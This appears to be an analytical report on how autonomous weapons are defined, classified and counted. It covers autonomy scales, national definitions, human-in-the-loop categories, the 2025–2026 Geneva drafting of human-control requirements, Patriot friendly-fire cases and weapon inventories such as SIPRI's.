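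A mine, by contrast, scores too high on the ten-level scale. It reaches the top because nobody intervenes once a soldier has armed it, so it ranks at least as high as a drone that hunts for vehicles. NIST's other two axes would correct this because a mine's task is simple, but they make the score depend on the mission and the surroundings. A Harpy would score lower searching an empty stretch of sea than searching over a city, and an inspector who finds one in a warehouse cannot know where its owner will send it. Huang and colleagues left open whether a system's level should be a weighted average over all its missions, and noted that working this out might take an enormous amount of effort.

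Autonomy scales don't determine which weapons a treaty covers. The NIST framework covers "unattended munitions" but excludes missiles, rockets and artillery. The Harpy flies like a drone but crashes into its target like a missile, so states would have to agree on its category before they could rate its autonomy.

A weapon with several modes has several levels of autonomy. The Phalanx moves from level 4 or 5 to level 6 or 7 when its crew turns a switch. Huang and colleagues distinguish a system's nominal level from its level at a given moment, which can change during a mission. If a treaty used the highest level a weapon can reach, it would be testing capability, much as the Geneva text does, and the lower levels would be irrelevant.

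### Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels

The strongest official criticism of levels of autonomy is in the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The Board advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and recommended that the department abandon the use of levels.

The task force believed that developers had misread Sheridan. The levels were meant to describe how a person and a computer were working together at a given moment, but military programmes had treated them as stages for vehicles to progress through. A vehicle can be at more than one level at the same time, because a person may control some of its functions while the computer controls others. The task force also found that programmes built around levels produced brittle designs that needed extra staff, because developers concentrated on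 the computer and neglected the people working with it.

The task force also complained that levels encourage fears of uncontrolled machines. It held that people supervise every system to some degree, and that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. This argument is weaker, because the task force wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomy and because a Harpy crew launches the munition without knowing which radar it will hit. The point that a system can operate at several levels at once does not depend on wanting more autonomy, and the drone with terminal guidance supports it.

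The task force proposed replacing levels with a framework that records which tasks the person and the computer each perform, how this division changes during a mission, and the design's trade-offs. The framework could help an engineer, but it produces a description of each weapon, which is hard to turn into a number for a treaty.

The same task force also recommended separating the autonomy software from the vehicle, so that the armed forces could upgrade the software without buying new vehicles. It wanted each service to start at least one such project, preferably on an existing platform. The autonomy level of a drone built this way depends on the software loaded at the time, so an inspector cannot determine it from the hardware.

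Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued four months after the task force's report, sorts weapons by what they do, not by numbered level. It is unclear whether any armed force still uses numbered levels in its procurement documents in 2025 and 2026. Politicians still use the idea of degrees. According to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, a House of Lords committee asked the British government in 2023 for working definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons, because autonomy exists on a spectrum.

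### Britain's test of understanding

Some governments have reserved the word "autonomous" for the top of the scale, meaning machines far more capable than those in service. Britain's Ministry of Defence did this in *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* (Wyatt, 2020) reports that, under the ministry's definition, an autonomous system had to be able to understand "higher level intent and direction". Such a machine could take a general aim, such as keeping a road closed, and work out for itself what to do.

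British doctrine published in 2017 kept the test and contrasted autonomous systems with automated ones, which follow set rules and produce predictable results. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the British approach with anticipating how people and AI might share an understanding of a battle. The approach also let the ministry promise that British weapons would always be under human control while the navy kept the Phalanx, because in the ministry's view a person sets the limits within which an automatic mode works.

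Critics answered that the test left nothing to regulate. In written evidence to the Lords committee, the researcher Tom Watts objected that it set a very high and possibly unattainable technical bar and differed from the definitions other states used (Watts, *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*). Wyatt thought the test distracted from the weapons that states were actually developing. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), reports that the British approach won little support at the first formal Geneva meeting in November 2017.

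The ministry moved away from its definition in stages. In 2017 it acknowledged that the definition differed from those of other states, as the British campaign group Article 36 noted in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) welcomed signs of flexibility in a new concept note and credited pressure from campaigners and parliament. In its 2022 AI policy, the government dropped the reference to higher-level intent. According to UNA-UK, a charity that promotes the work of the United Nations in Britain, that policy treats weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" as unacceptable.

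Britain has not replaced the old test with a new definition. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Tsagas (2025) reports that the government declined to adopt one in 2024 because definitions often underpin policy and could lead to legal instruments that restrict certain systems and put national defence at risk. The government objected more to these consequences than to the difficulty of writing a good definition. In Geneva, however, Britain argued in September 2026 for keeping the broad word "can" in the characterization.

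### China, France and Russia

In an April 2018 position paper, China set out five characteristics of autonomous weapons. The weapon must carry a lethal payload, operate without human intervention or control during the "entire process of executing a task", and be impossible to terminate once started. It must also kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets, and learn from its surroundings, expanding its abilities beyond human expectations.

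That month China also became the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to endorse a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Wyatt concludes that a ban based on China's definition would leave most of the developing market in autonomous weapons untouched. China had become a major exporter of drones, including armed ones, so a narrow definition also suited its industry. The indiscriminate-effect criterion adds little, because humanitarian law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish between targets. In 2022 China told the Geneva group that weapons with the five characteristics were unacceptable and that highly autonomous weapons under human control could be acceptable. The criteria thus became the threshold for a ban and left room for other rules on weapons that do not meet it.

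France's 2016 working definition required a "total absence of human supervision", with no communication or control link to the military chain of command. The weapon would also move, adapt to its environment, and choose and fire at targets without human approval. France expected such a weapon to learn, because nobody could program responses to every military situation in advance. France excluded existing automatic systems and noted that full autonomy conflicts with a commander's need for accurate information and operational control.

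In 2021 France's defence ethics committee distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it rejected, from partially autonomous ones, which it accepted under conditions. This two-step scale of autonomy resembles the Lords committee's proposal, but France uses it to decide which weapons it will build.

Russia has described lethal autonomous weapons to the Geneva group as fully autonomous uncrewed devices, "other than ordnance", that carry out combat and support missions without any operator involvement. It has argued that states should not single out existing highly automated weapons for urgent restrictions. This fits its broader position that humanitarian law is sufficient.

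The characterization that the Geneva group adopted in September 2026 includes none of these high thresholds, and none of the four governments used the consensus rule to block it.

### Whether a high bar exempts every existing weapon

The charge is largely right for the four test weapons, because none of them understands a commander's intent and so all of them fail the British test. The Danish institute describes the scale behind that test as running from automatic systems, which give simple mechanical responses, to automated systems, which follow more complex rules, to autonomous systems, which have artificial intelligence. On that scale, the mine is automatic, and the Phalanx and the Harpy are automated.

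The University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems*, a guide by law researchers dated October 2020, found that no existing weapon met China's criteria. The simplest weapon, an armed anti-personnel mine, comes closest. It is lethal, acts without human control, cannot be stopped remotely from exploding and injures whoever steps on it, but it does not learn. The Harpy, whose choice of target is one of the main reasons for having a definition, also does not meet the criterion of indiscriminate effect, because it looks for particular radar signals.

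The Harpy comes closer to meeting the French definition because it flies, searches and attacks without approval, and may do so without a link to its crew. It still doesn't qualify, because it identifies targets using signals its crew loaded beforehand, while France had in mind a weapon that chooses targets independently of programmed criteria. Russia's definition excludes ordnance, which rules out the Harpy and the mine, and probably the small strike drone, since it explodes on its target. A reusable armed drone that hunted vehicles without an operator could meet the Russian definition.

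A definition that requires a high degree of autonomy can still cover existing weapons. In 2017 the Netherlands defined an autonomous weapon as one that, after a human decides to deploy it, selects and engages targets matching set criteria in an attack that nobody can stop once launched. UNIDIR expected this definition to cover very few systems. A Harpy that its crew could not recall would be one of them.

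In 2017 UNIDIR considered it unclear whether AI could reliably recognise human intentions, and expected the problem to remain unsolved for some time. Language models now carry out long tasks from loosely worded instructions, so a weapon that interprets a general order is a realistic prospect. Britain's old test might eventually cover some real weapons, then, but it would still exclude the Harpy.

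Verifying that a weapon meets such a definition would be harder than building one that does. UNIDIR could not see how anyone would test whether a weapon "understands" an order. Learning is no easier to observe, because developers can freeze a system's learning before they deploy it and turn it back on later.

Definitions that require every feature on a list are also easy to evade. A state could take a weapon outside the Chinese definition by adding a radio command that stops it, or outside the French one by having it report to headquarters once an hour. An inspector might find the radio but could not establish that anyone would use it in war. Outsiders could hardly disprove a state's declaration that it had no weapons meeting such a definition, and the state could keep adding Harpies and vehicle-hunting drones without breaking the limit.

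## Definitions by the human's place in the targeting process

Another way to define an autonomous weapon is by what people do while it finds and attacks a target, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is. Soldiers and diplomats usually describe people's role in terms of a loop, the repeated sequence of observing, deciding and acting.

### In, on and out of the loop

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sort weapons into three categories by the part a person plays in selecting and engaging specific targets:

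- **Human in the loop:** the weapon attacks only a target, or a specific group of targets, that a person has decided to attack.
- **Human on the loop:** the weapon selects and attacks targets that no person has chosen, but people can watch it and halt it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the weapon selects and attacks targets that no person has chosen, and people cannot watch it or halt it.

Most guided weapons belong in the first category. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres, then homed in on the noise of a ship's propeller. The submarine's crew was in the loop because they fired it at a ship they had already found. Scharre and Horowitz place missile defences such as the American Patriot and Aegis in the second category, and counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such systems. In 2015, the Harpy was the only operational loitering munition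 they could find in the third category.

The categories combine two questions, who chose the target and whether anyone can still stop the attack. A fighter pilot who fires a missile that locks on after launch may be unable to recall it but is still in the loop. A Phalanx crew can stop its gun at any moment but is only on the loop, because the gun selects the targets. A person in the loop therefore doesn't necessarily have more control after firing than a person on the loop.

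A person can be in the loop without having seen the target. In air combat beyond visual range, a computer identifies the other aircraft from radar data, and the pilot has no picture of it. Scharre and Horowitz still count the pilot as in the loop because the pilot weighs that data against other information and decides whether to fire.

### One strike, stage by stage

The loop covers only a small part of how armed forces plan an attack. NATO's doctrine describes a joint targeting cycle with six phases. Suppose a commander wants to open a safe route for aircraft and a mobile air-defence radar stands in the way. In the first phase, the commander sets the objective. In the second, staff develop the targets, which means working out which radars matter and whether the law allows an attack on them. In the third, they compare the available weapons and estimate the likely damage, including harm to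 civilians. In the fourth, the commander decides what to attack and assigns a unit, which plans and carries out the mission in the fifth. In the sixth, analysts assess the result.

In the fifth phase, crews who attack moving or newly discovered targets follow a faster sequence called find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The table shows these steps for an attack on the radar by a crewed aircraft and by a Harpy.

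| Step | Crewed aircraft | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The crew notices a radar signal on its receiver | The munition detects the signal |
| Fix | The crew and analysts locate and identify the source | The munition compares the signal with its library |
| Track | The crew keeps watch in case the radar moves | The munition homes in on the signal |
| Target | An officer checks the surroundings, chooses a weapon and approves the attack | Nobody acts, because the crew's decision to launch covered every matching radar in the area |
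| Engage | The pilot fires | The munition dives |
| Assess | Analysts study images of the site | Analysts do the same, if they know where the munition struck |

People can act at every step of the first attack. In the second, they take part in every phase before launch but do not act again until after impact. A government could claim that people were involved throughout the targeting cycle, and a critic could reply that nobody decided to hit this radar. Both would be telling the truth, because they would be describing different parts of the process. The loop categories support the critic's view because they are based only on the choice of the specific target, which is also where Sari draws the line.

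### Meaningful human control and its rivals

Several standards are meant to specify how much human involvement is enough. Unlike the loop categories, which sort weapons into types, these standards set a requirement for using a weapon.

Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It has no agreed legal definition, but its supporters broadly agree on what it involves. In the final week of the 2026 talks, Stop Killer Robots named two core components: users must adequately understand how the system works, and they must sufficiently limit its operation and effects (United Nations transcript). Human Rights Watch is more demanding about timing. At an online meeting in May 2025, it argued that people should exercise control at the time of the attack rather than long before, because whether civilian harm is excessive depends on circumstances that change quickly (Varella,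 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*). A Harpy that circles for hours before attacking would almost certainly fail that test.

The United States prefers a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Directive 3000.09 says the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to apply when it uses force. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately not a fixed threshold. What counts can vary with the system, the mission and even the function within one weapon, so a defence against drones may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition over a city. This makes sense as guidance for a commander, but as a treaty standard it would let each state decide for itself what is appropriate. In March 2026 the American delegation in Geneva rejected the term "human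 control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which would be even harder to check.

The Geneva drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise between these positions. Australia, Austria, Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the Red Cross, among others, supported the phrase in May 2025, although Austria and Belgium would have preferred the word "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Russia called the phrase subjective and said it had no general relation to international law. The United States pointed out that governments did not agree on what it meant, and wanted the group to write out the existing legal rules and specific measures for applying them.

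Under the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, states were to keep these weapons under a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses legal obligations. They were to limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks so that users could anticipate and control the effects. The system was not to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. Users were to be able to deactivate it in time or rely on a mechanism that made it destroy or neutralise itself.

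These measures intentionally did not require a person to approve each attack, or even to watch it. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects and engages a target, and the Red Cross said that the law requires control over a weapon's effects, not constant physical control of the weapon. A Harpy crew could satisfy most of the measures by confining the munition to a stretch of desert, loading only military radar signals into it and setting it to destroy itself when its fuel runs low.

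### How "human" lost a word

By July 2026 the requirement was in paragraph 36 of the draft report and still had four groups of measures, which Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep. In August the chair suggested replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment", which would remove "human" from in front of "control".

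Israel welcomed the change. According to the United Nations transcript of the debate, it feared that the older phrase suggested ongoing human control over the system, whereas people might exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom also supported the new phrase, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state needs. On that view, a software limit that keeps a drone inside a boundary is itself a form of control. Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the original wording but were willing to accept the new one, Greece on the understanding that humans still exercised the control. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" linked to both nouns.

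Delegations also debated a proposal that people should keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this would be impossible in air defence, where threats can arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to have time to intervene meaningfully. This is a fair description of the Phalanx. It also implies that a supervisor's ability to stop such a weapon may not protect the first thing it fires at, which advocates of human oversight often don't mention.

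The group kept "control and human judgment" in the report it adopted. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch described the result to the preparatory committee as a requirement that is intended to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict and that specifies how people exercise control and judgement. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey gave a narrower reading, stating that these references set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control (United Nations transcript, 4 September).

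In the last days of bargaining, negotiators also removed provisions that supported the standard. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, and that the final version omitted earlier references to ethical considerations and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Russia and the United States also forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI.

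Pakistan had explained during the week why the deleted terms mattered. Under paragraph 36, people are to determine from the anticipated effects that an attack will be lawful. They can do that only if they can predict what the system will do and it behaves that way consistently. The adopted report keeps a more general requirement that people can understand how these weapons work and what effects to expect. But without the four specific terms, a state has more room to say that its commanders exercised judgement over a system whose behaviour they could not really foresee.

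### What happened to the Patriot crews

Whether a person in or on the loop makes much difference depends on how people behave when they work with fast machines. Most of the evidence comes from air defence, because navies and armies have run air defence systems in automatic and semi-automatic modes for decades.

The Patriot is a ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its crew can require an operator's command for each launch or let the system fire by itself unless someone stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

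On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border hit a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men aboard. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado had not responded to the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired.

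On 2 April 2003, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, and the system fired as soon as they were ready because it was in automatic mode.

The crew that hit the Tornado was in the loop, because it decided to fire. The crew that hit the F/A-18 was on the loop, and did not realise how few steps remained between its last order and a launch. Both crews acted on information that the computer had already got wrong. Two cases are too few to show which arrangement is safer, but they show that neither prevents this kind of error.

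A Defense Science Board task force similarly found in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

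Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts looked for the same pattern more widely in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), published by the University of Southern Denmark and the campaign group Drone Wars UK. They catalogued 28 air defence systems with automated or autonomous features and examined well-known failures, including the Patriot cases and the US downing of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They found that as machines took over more of the work, operators had changed from active controllers into supervisors whose task was both minimal and impossibly complex. An operator may have little to do for hours and then have seconds to work out whether the system has made a mistake.

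Bode and Watts argue that to exercise meaningful control, an operator must understand how the system makes its targeting decisions, understand the surrounding situation, and be able to question the system instead of over-trusting it. They conclude that human control over specific targeting decisions has become meaningless in some situations. Because they selected only failures, their cases cannot show how often supervisors catch errors in normal service. The cases are better evidence of how supervision breaks down, and on that point they closely match the findings of the official inquiries.

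### Approval under pressure

More recent evidence suggests that requiring a person to approve each target does not solve the problem when targets arrive quickly. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a series of images, each marked as ally or enemy and shown for less than a second. They then had to say whether one of the images, now unmarked, showed an enemy. A robot gave its assessment, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

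The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. Participants still changed their answers in roughly two thirds of the cases where the robot contradicted them, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The participants were not trained soldiers and the images were deliberately hard to remember, so these figures are not an error rate for real crews, but the experiment isolates the effect of a machine's confident advice on a person who is unsure.

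In the war in Gaza, Israel's Lavender system generated tens of thousands of suggested human targets. The Lieber Institute article describes operators who spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike, often doing little more than rubber-stamping it. This account comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli officers, and the Israeli military has disputed it. If it is accurate, these operators were in the loop by Scharre and Horowitz's definition, since a person approved every target. The number of targets, rather than an incoming missile, set their pace.

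### Thirty vetoes in ten seconds

In a hypothetical case, an air defence system detects thirty objects at once and alerts its operator that it will attack all of them in ten seconds unless the operator vetoes some or all of the attacks.

An operator with ten seconds to make thirty decisions has a third of a second for each, a sixtieth of the time that the Lavender operators reportedly took. If a trained operator needs five seconds to read the data on one object and decide, the operator can review two objects, and the other 28 attacks go ahead without review. If one of the thirty objects is a friendly aircraft and nothing on the screen distinguishes it, the operator has a one in fifteen chance of reviewing it. The operator could stop all the attacks, but if the other 29 objects are missiles, that would leave the base undefended.

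Under Scharre and Horowitz's definition, this operator is on the loop because they are monitoring the system and can halt it. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that supervisors may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement and may only be able to stop the system from continuing, but such supervisors still meet the definition.

Classifying each engagement separately would be more accurate. The operator is on the loop for the two attacks there was time to review and, in practice, out of the loop for the other 28. The system as a whole then has no single classification, because the operator's role depends on how many objects arrive together. If only two arrived, the same operator could examine both in the same ten seconds.

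The July 2024 Geneva draft would have dealt with part of this problem because it also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", wording that Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported as a safeguard against bad-faith interpretations. The clause was gone by December 2025. The air defence system probably still falls within the characterization under the capability test adopted in September 2026, because it can complete the attacks if the operator does nothing. The lost clause would have added a judgement about the operator's contribution, but nobody had said how many seconds make an input more than nominal.

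### The four weapons, and what changes their category

The table places the test weapons in the loop categories and lists what could move each one.

| Weapon | Position of the human | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | On the loop | The crew turns a switch, or too many missiles arrive at once |
| Phalanx, manual mode | In the loop | The crew turns a switch |
| Harpy | Out of the loop | A version with a video link and an operator who approves the dive |
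| Strike drone, remote control only | In the loop | New software |
| Strike drone, terminal guidance | In the loop, even after the link fails | New software |
| Strike drone, software that finds vehicles | On the loop while a pilot watches and can abort, otherwise out | Jamming, or a pilot who is watching another drone |
| Anti-personnel mine | Out of the loop | Nothing short of rebuilding it with a remote trigger |

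The drone that finds vehicles by itself is the hardest entry to classify. Its pilot may be on the loop at takeoff and out of the loop two minutes later because an enemy jammer has cut the link. The jamming changes the weapon's category, and the state that launched the drone may not know. If one pilot supervises twenty such drones, each drone's category also depends on whether the pilot is watching it.

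These categories are unsuitable for counting because they describe how people use a weapon at a given moment. A Patriot battery can be in automatic mode at noon and need an operator's command for each launch by one o'clock, with the same missiles on the same launchers. A limit on the number of weapons whose operators are out of the loop would therefore apply to a total that changes when operators switch modes, as with the SPICE-250 bomb and its user setting.

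Published descriptions of a single weapon can conflict. Scharre and Horowitz found this with a South Korean sentry robot stationed on one of the world's most closely watched borders. According to some sources, it had a mode in which it could fire at people by itself under supervision. According to others, a person had to authorise each shot.

An inspector could tell from the hardware that a munition with no receiver cannot have a human on the loop after launch, because nobody can send it a command to stop. That would not distinguish a homing missile fired at a chosen ship from one sent to search for any ship, as both may lack a receiver. Scharre and Horowitz note that classifying such weapons requires looking at doctrine and procedures as well as technical specifications. Foreign inspectors can read a doctrine manual if the owner shows them one, but they would need records made during a particular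 attack to prove that a person took part in it.

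## Inventories of autonomous weapons and why their totals differ

Several research groups have used public sources to list the autonomous weapons that armed forces already have. Their best-known totals are 30 (a number of countries), 284 and 381. The totals differ mostly because the groups chose to count different things, and much less because they disagreed about particular weapons. The groups also had no common test to apply. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how armed forces work with robots, notes that there is still no accepted benchmark for deciding objectively whether a device is a fully autonomous weapon.

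### Thirty countries

The figure of at least 30 countries with human-supervised defensive systems comes from a 2015 paper by Scharre and Horowitz for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Its appendix describes 16 systems. Six defend ships, bases or areas against aircraft and missiles, and ten are active protection systems, which are mounted on tanks and shoot down incoming rockets. The appendix gives each system's maker, date of introduction and known operators, mostly from company pages and the trade press.

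The inventory counts countries, so the United States counts once even though it has four of the six air and missile defence systems. Chile also counts once, although it appears only as an operator of the Dutch Goalkeeper gun. Countries that "have in development" such a system are included too. South Africa seems to be included because of a vehicle protection system that was due in 2015, for which the appendix lists no buyer, only reported interest from Pakistan and India.

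The count of thirty countries is a minimum, because the appendix states that 25 navies use the Phalanx but names only 16 of the countries. As many as nine operators could be missing from this gun alone. Scharre and Horowitz wanted to show that supervised automation was old and common, which didn't require a complete list. They argued that a definition of autonomous weapons that includes large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong.

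### Roff's 284 weapons

In 2016 Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, built a much larger dataset. Diplomats in Geneva kept returning to the same two or three examples, such as the Harpy, and the Red Cross had asked for more data on weapons in service. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) explains that Roff took the five largest arms-exporting countries (the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany), identified their major manufacturers, and recorded which of those companies' weapons were in service. Her dataset contained 284 systems.

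The 284 systems in the dataset are a broad sample of modern weapons, which Roff selected without requiring autonomy and then scored for automation. The dataset omits the Harpy, the weapon that diplomats cited most, because it is made in Israel, which is not among the five countries covered.

The scoring system is in Roff and Moyes (2017), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, a set of project slides and a briefing paper. The slides list 15 key variables. Fourteen of them record whether a weapon has a capability, such as homing, ranking targets or learning, and the other grades its fire control from 0 to 4. Roff combined most of these variables into three indices, each a weighted sum with a maximum of 1:

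- **Self-mobility** covers moving, navigating, homing and staying in an area.
- **Self-direction** covers identifying, telling apart, ranking and acquiring targets.
- **Self-determination** covers the decision to engage, sharing information automatically, setting goals, changing goals and learning.

Roff found that most "smart" weapons score high on the first two indices and that few, if any, have self-determination. But a weapon can fire on its own and still score low on self-determination. The decision to engage, which is the capability at the centre of the Geneva talks, is only one of that index's five parts, and the others include some that hardly any weapon had in 2016. If, for simplicity, all five parts carry equal weight, a Phalanx in automatic mode would score 0.2 for the decision to engage and nothing more, unless it shares data automatically. A Harpy would also score about 0.2,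 even though it chooses which radar to destroy.

Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* reached a different conclusion from the same data. It discussed the homing missile, which a person aims and launches but which then steers itself to the target. If homing, one of Roff's variables, counts as autonomy, then autonomous weapons have existed for decades. The dataset is compatible with both conclusions because it sets no threshold above which a weapon counts as autonomous.

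### SIPRI's 381 systems

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published the most detailed inventory in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen 2017). The inventory counts any military system that can do something autonomously in at least one of five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence, working with other systems or people, and managing its own condition. It concentrates on 12 countries with large arms industries and covers systems under development as well as those in service. More than half the entries are unarmed systems, which are included because someone might later arm them.

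The inventory draws on industry guides, company websites, press releases, newspapers, interviews, scientific articles and YouTube videos. Its compilers tried to find three independent sources for each system and colour-coded each piece of information by reliability. The inventory counts models, so the Phalanx is one entry however many mounts a navy owns.

The total of 381, dated April 2017, is often less useful than the smaller totals within it.

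| What the SIPRI dataset counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Military systems with at least one autonomous function | 381 |
| Those known to be armed | 175 |
| Systems with some autonomy in targeting, armed or not | 154 |
| Armed systems with some autonomy in targeting | 130 |
| Armed systems that can, or might be able to, attack without a person's direct involvement | 80 |
| Systems known to be able to do so | 49 |

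SIPRI's research puts the number of weapon models that can attack on their own between 49 and 80. The total is uncertain because, even after a year of research, specialists could not establish whether 31 systems with software that helps operators find targets can also fire without approval. A further 50 systems leave the decision to fire to a person.

Boulanin and Verbruggen, who compiled the largest inventory, found that weapons able to attack on their own were mostly defensive, and that people supervised them and used the automatic mode only when there was too little time to respond. Loitering weapons were the only offensive type. They also recommended that the Geneva talks discuss autonomy in weapons function by function instead of treating autonomous weapons as a general category. They thus doubted that the category a treaty would have to count was useful.

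SIPRI left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, mainly because cataloguing them would have required a separate study. Roff's dataset includes many of them, and Boulanin and Verbruggen refer readers to it. But readers can't simply add the two totals, because both cover other weapons from the same manufacturers.

### Lists made by campaigners

More recent inventories come mainly from organisations that want a treaty. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2022), an early product of Stop Killer Robots' monitoring project, Automated Decision Research, describes ten examples. An earlier edition (PAX, 2021) explains that the ten show how diverse such systems are in capability, scale, operating environment and country of origin. Because they are illustrations, their number does not indicate how many such systems exist.

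The examples still show how hard it is to settle on a unit to count. They include the Kargu, a Turkish loitering munition; an American armed ground vehicle; and Agile Condor, a high-performance computer that has no warhead or gun and is designed for use aboard a drone. Listing Agile Condor makes sense to a campaigner because it could give an existing drone new abilities. If a treaty listed it, it would be unclear whether the limit applied to the computer, the drone, or only the two together.

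Automated Decision Research also maintains a database of weapon systems, and the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has one called Autonomous Weapons Watch. The cover of the institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) shows six systems from that database: American and Israeli drones, an Israeli uncrewed boat, and Chinese and South Korean ground vehicles. The South Korean vehicle, Hanwha's Arion-SMET (small multipurpose equipment transport), can carry either supplies or a machine gun. A watch list has good reason to include it, but a treaty that counted every vehicle of this kind as a weapon would include some used only for transport.

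No current published total covers every type of autonomous weapon. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) reported that, to its authors' knowledge, no up-to-date work had reviewed autonomous weapons comprehensively across land, sea and air. It also equates "truly autonomous" weapons with uncrewed ones. Taken literally, this would include every remotely piloted drone and exclude the Phalanx on a crewed ship.

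Some large figures from the war in Ukraine are in yet another unit, components. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced that it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. Each kit is a small computer that gives a drone terminal guidance. The figure is a planned delivery, so it does not show how many drones carried a kit on any given day, and most of those that did would soon have been destroyed.

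### The same weapons in two inventories

CNAS counted at least 30 countries with automatic air defences in 2015, and SIPRI counted at least 89 in 2017. New purchases in those two years do not explain a gap of about 60 countries. The CNAS appendix lists six air and missile defence systems as selected examples, five of them American or Russian. SIPRI found 11 American and eight Russian models. SIPRI's list goes back to the Soviet S-75 missile of 1957, while the oldest system in the CNAS appendix is the Phalanx of 1980.

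The two groups may also have applied different thresholds. CNAS counted systems with a mode in which the weapon fires unless a person stops it. SIPRI refers to "automatic" air defence systems in its text but adds "semi-automatic" ones in the title of its map, so some of the 89 countries may own only systems that fire when an operator approves. For a treaty on weapons that select their own targets, the relevant count is above 30 but may be below 89.

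The counts of loitering munitions differ less, and the reasons are easier to trace. In their CNAS paper, Scharre and Horowitz found one operational model that chose its own targets, the Harpy. Boulanin and Verbruggen, in their SIPRI study, found four, all Israeli: the Harpy, its successors the Harop and the Harpy NG, and the Orbiter 1K. Timing may explain why the Orbiter 1K is missing from the CNAS count, since its maker unveiled a new loitering weapon in May 2015, three months after that paper. The Harop and the Harpy NG can work either with an operator or alone, and SIPRI counted any weapon that had an autonomous mode. That criterion is close to the capability test that the Geneva group adopted in 2026.

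SIPRI also set a minimum loitering time of 30 minutes. This excludes the American Switchblade, which can stay up for ten minutes, although Boulanin and Verbruggen acknowledge that people commonly call it a loitering weapon. The threshold doesn't affect the count of four, because the Switchblade is remotely operated. But it would exclude many of the small strike drones that have since become common, because they fly for less than half an hour.

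Scharre and Horowitz also count the PMK-2, a sea mine in Russian and Chinese service that releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes, because the mine in effect chooses the ship. SIPRI groups such mines with guided munitions, which it excluded. SIPRI's report describes the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile as operational and able to search an assigned area for armoured vehicles that nobody has individually selected. Scharre and Horowitz do not include Brimstone among their exceptions. SIPRI left it out of its 381 systems because it is a missile, so its total of 49 omits a weapon that its own report describes as selecting targets.

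Inventories differ just as often over development status. The CNAS appendix lists the United States as the operator of two vehicle protection systems that were still in development. SIPRI also includes the United States among ten countries that had developed or acquired vehicles with such protection, but adds that the country had never formally acquired or fielded any. Of the 17 protection systems in SIPRI's dataset, seven were in use, three were still in development, six were complete but had no buyer, and one had been retired.

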